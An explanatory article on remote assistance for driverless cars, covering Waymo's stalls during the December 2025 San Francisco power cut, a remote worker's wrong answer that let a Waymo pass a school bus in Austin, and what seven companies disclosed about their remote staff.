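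This case was easier because she had got up and walked to the kerb herself, so it doesn't show that a Waymo could detect someone underneath the car. The car doesn't need to detect that if it stays still until a person has checked underneath.

### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping also causes problems when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also request a remote worker's confirmation before proceeding, and wait at the junction for a reply.

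In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote help rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. This was around sunset, and the fading light may have made the junctions harder to interpret, though Waymo doesn't give this as a reason. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

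The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Only 829 cars were there, so when SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, it seems to be counting stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the number at dark signals is unknown.

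Individually, the cars did fairly well. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve round them. According to SFCTA, Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

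An example with invented figures shows how a backlog like this builds up. Suppose 20 remote workers cover 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and no car waits long. If the dark signals then make each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the cars would need 80 answers a minute to keep moving. They can get only 40, so each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other ten, so at any moment half the fleet is blocking the road.

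A shared pool of helpers works as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. A power cut gives them all the same problem at once, and an earthquake would too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also hit mobile networks, and extra remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

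Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director who said that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and the company has not published figures on how safely its cars cross dark junctions without it.

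### Austin, 12 January 2026

Three weeks after the power cut, a car asked for remote help, promptly received an answer and broke the law as a result. According to NTSB, the incident happened in clear weather at about 7:55 am on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

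An empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction, in the left eastbound through lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the lane to its right. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

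The car first responded correctly, but the human fallback overrode that response. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus recall update two months earlier, but a software fix can't prevent an error that a person introduces afterwards.

NTSB has not explained the worker's answer. Network delay is an unlikely cause because the signals stayed on throughout, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown them on. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" to either part would have let the car proceed. The worker may have seen other traffic passing the bus and drawn the wrong conclusion, but that is speculation.

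A car could give such an answer less weight. Suppose its own software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and remote workers answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A one-in-six chance of driving past children who are boarding is far too high when the car could wait a little longer and ask again. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would have lowered the chance to 2%. NTSB doesn't report the confidence level of Waymo's software.

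Wrong answers from remote staff can also affect later driving. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the US Senate that plans its remote staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data". If staff approved a bad plan by mistake and nobody caught the error, the driving policy would have another bad example to copy.

The NTSB report is still preliminary. According to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*, an agency spokesperson expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it will appear in 2027 at the earliest. Its recommendations will not be binding. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to several earlier NTSB recommendations on automated driving.

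### Advice or control?

Companies say that their remote staff advise the car but don't drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote workers answer specific questions instead of watching the cars continuously, and that the software can reject their answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. If a request goes unanswered, the company says, the truck would pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre.

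A half-second interruption in the mobile network can cause a crash if a person is steering the car remotely, but it only prolongs the wait if the car is waiting for advice. The car's software can also refuse a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, cites the Austin incident to dispute the industry's assurance that a car would ignore dangerous advice. The objection is sound when the software sent the question because it was unsure, since it is then much harder for it to reject a wrong answer. The worker in Michigan did not control the steering or pedals, but the answer "No" settled whether the car would move.

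### What the companies disclose about remote staff

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Most did say where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and office.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
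| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |

These delays exclude the time a person needs to pick up the request, look at the scene and decide. This response time can last minutes, and it became unmanageable in San Francisco.

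In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That level of staffing provides 11,760 working hours a week, or at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. The true average must be lower because staff are sometimes idle, but a single ride could still need several answers. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a hearing in March to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published these worldwide totals two weeks before.

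Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't prove that someone knows American traffic rules. The concern is fair for school buses in particular, since drivers in much of the world aren't used to having to stop for them, though the remote worker who made a mistake about one in Austin was in Michigan.

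Training and working hours vary by company. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, partly on a closed course. May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts. The letters from Aurora, May Mobility and Motional don't include how often workers answer wrongly, a figure that matters given what happened in Austin.

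Waymo also has an Event Response Team for crashes, based only in the United States. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped vehicle, so even at Waymo, remote help is not always limited to advice.

Tesla openly allows its remote staff, as a last resort, to take over a car travelling at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to TechSpot. The low speed reduces the possible harm, but a car at 10 mph still covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that Markey's office cites as enough to make remote driving dangerous. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a crash report with NHTSA that formally counts as a remote-operator collision.

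### A car that nobody on board can drive

NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a day after Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in September 2026. NHTSA is examining whether a car without a steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal complies with federal rules. Because the inquiry is about equipment, a finding that the car complies wouldn't show that it can choose a safe place to stop or recognise that someone is lying underneath it.

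The Cybercab's missing steering wheel makes little difference to passengers, since people riding in the back of a Waymo don't act as its fallback either, but it matters more once a car has stalled. During the power cut, San Francisco's emergency crews switched two Waymos to manual and moved them out of the way. In Austin, a police officer at a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move another Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. An officer couldn't drive a Cybercab away, so unless Tesla has provided some other control, the car will stay where it stopped until its software recovers, a remote operator gets through or a tow truck arrives.
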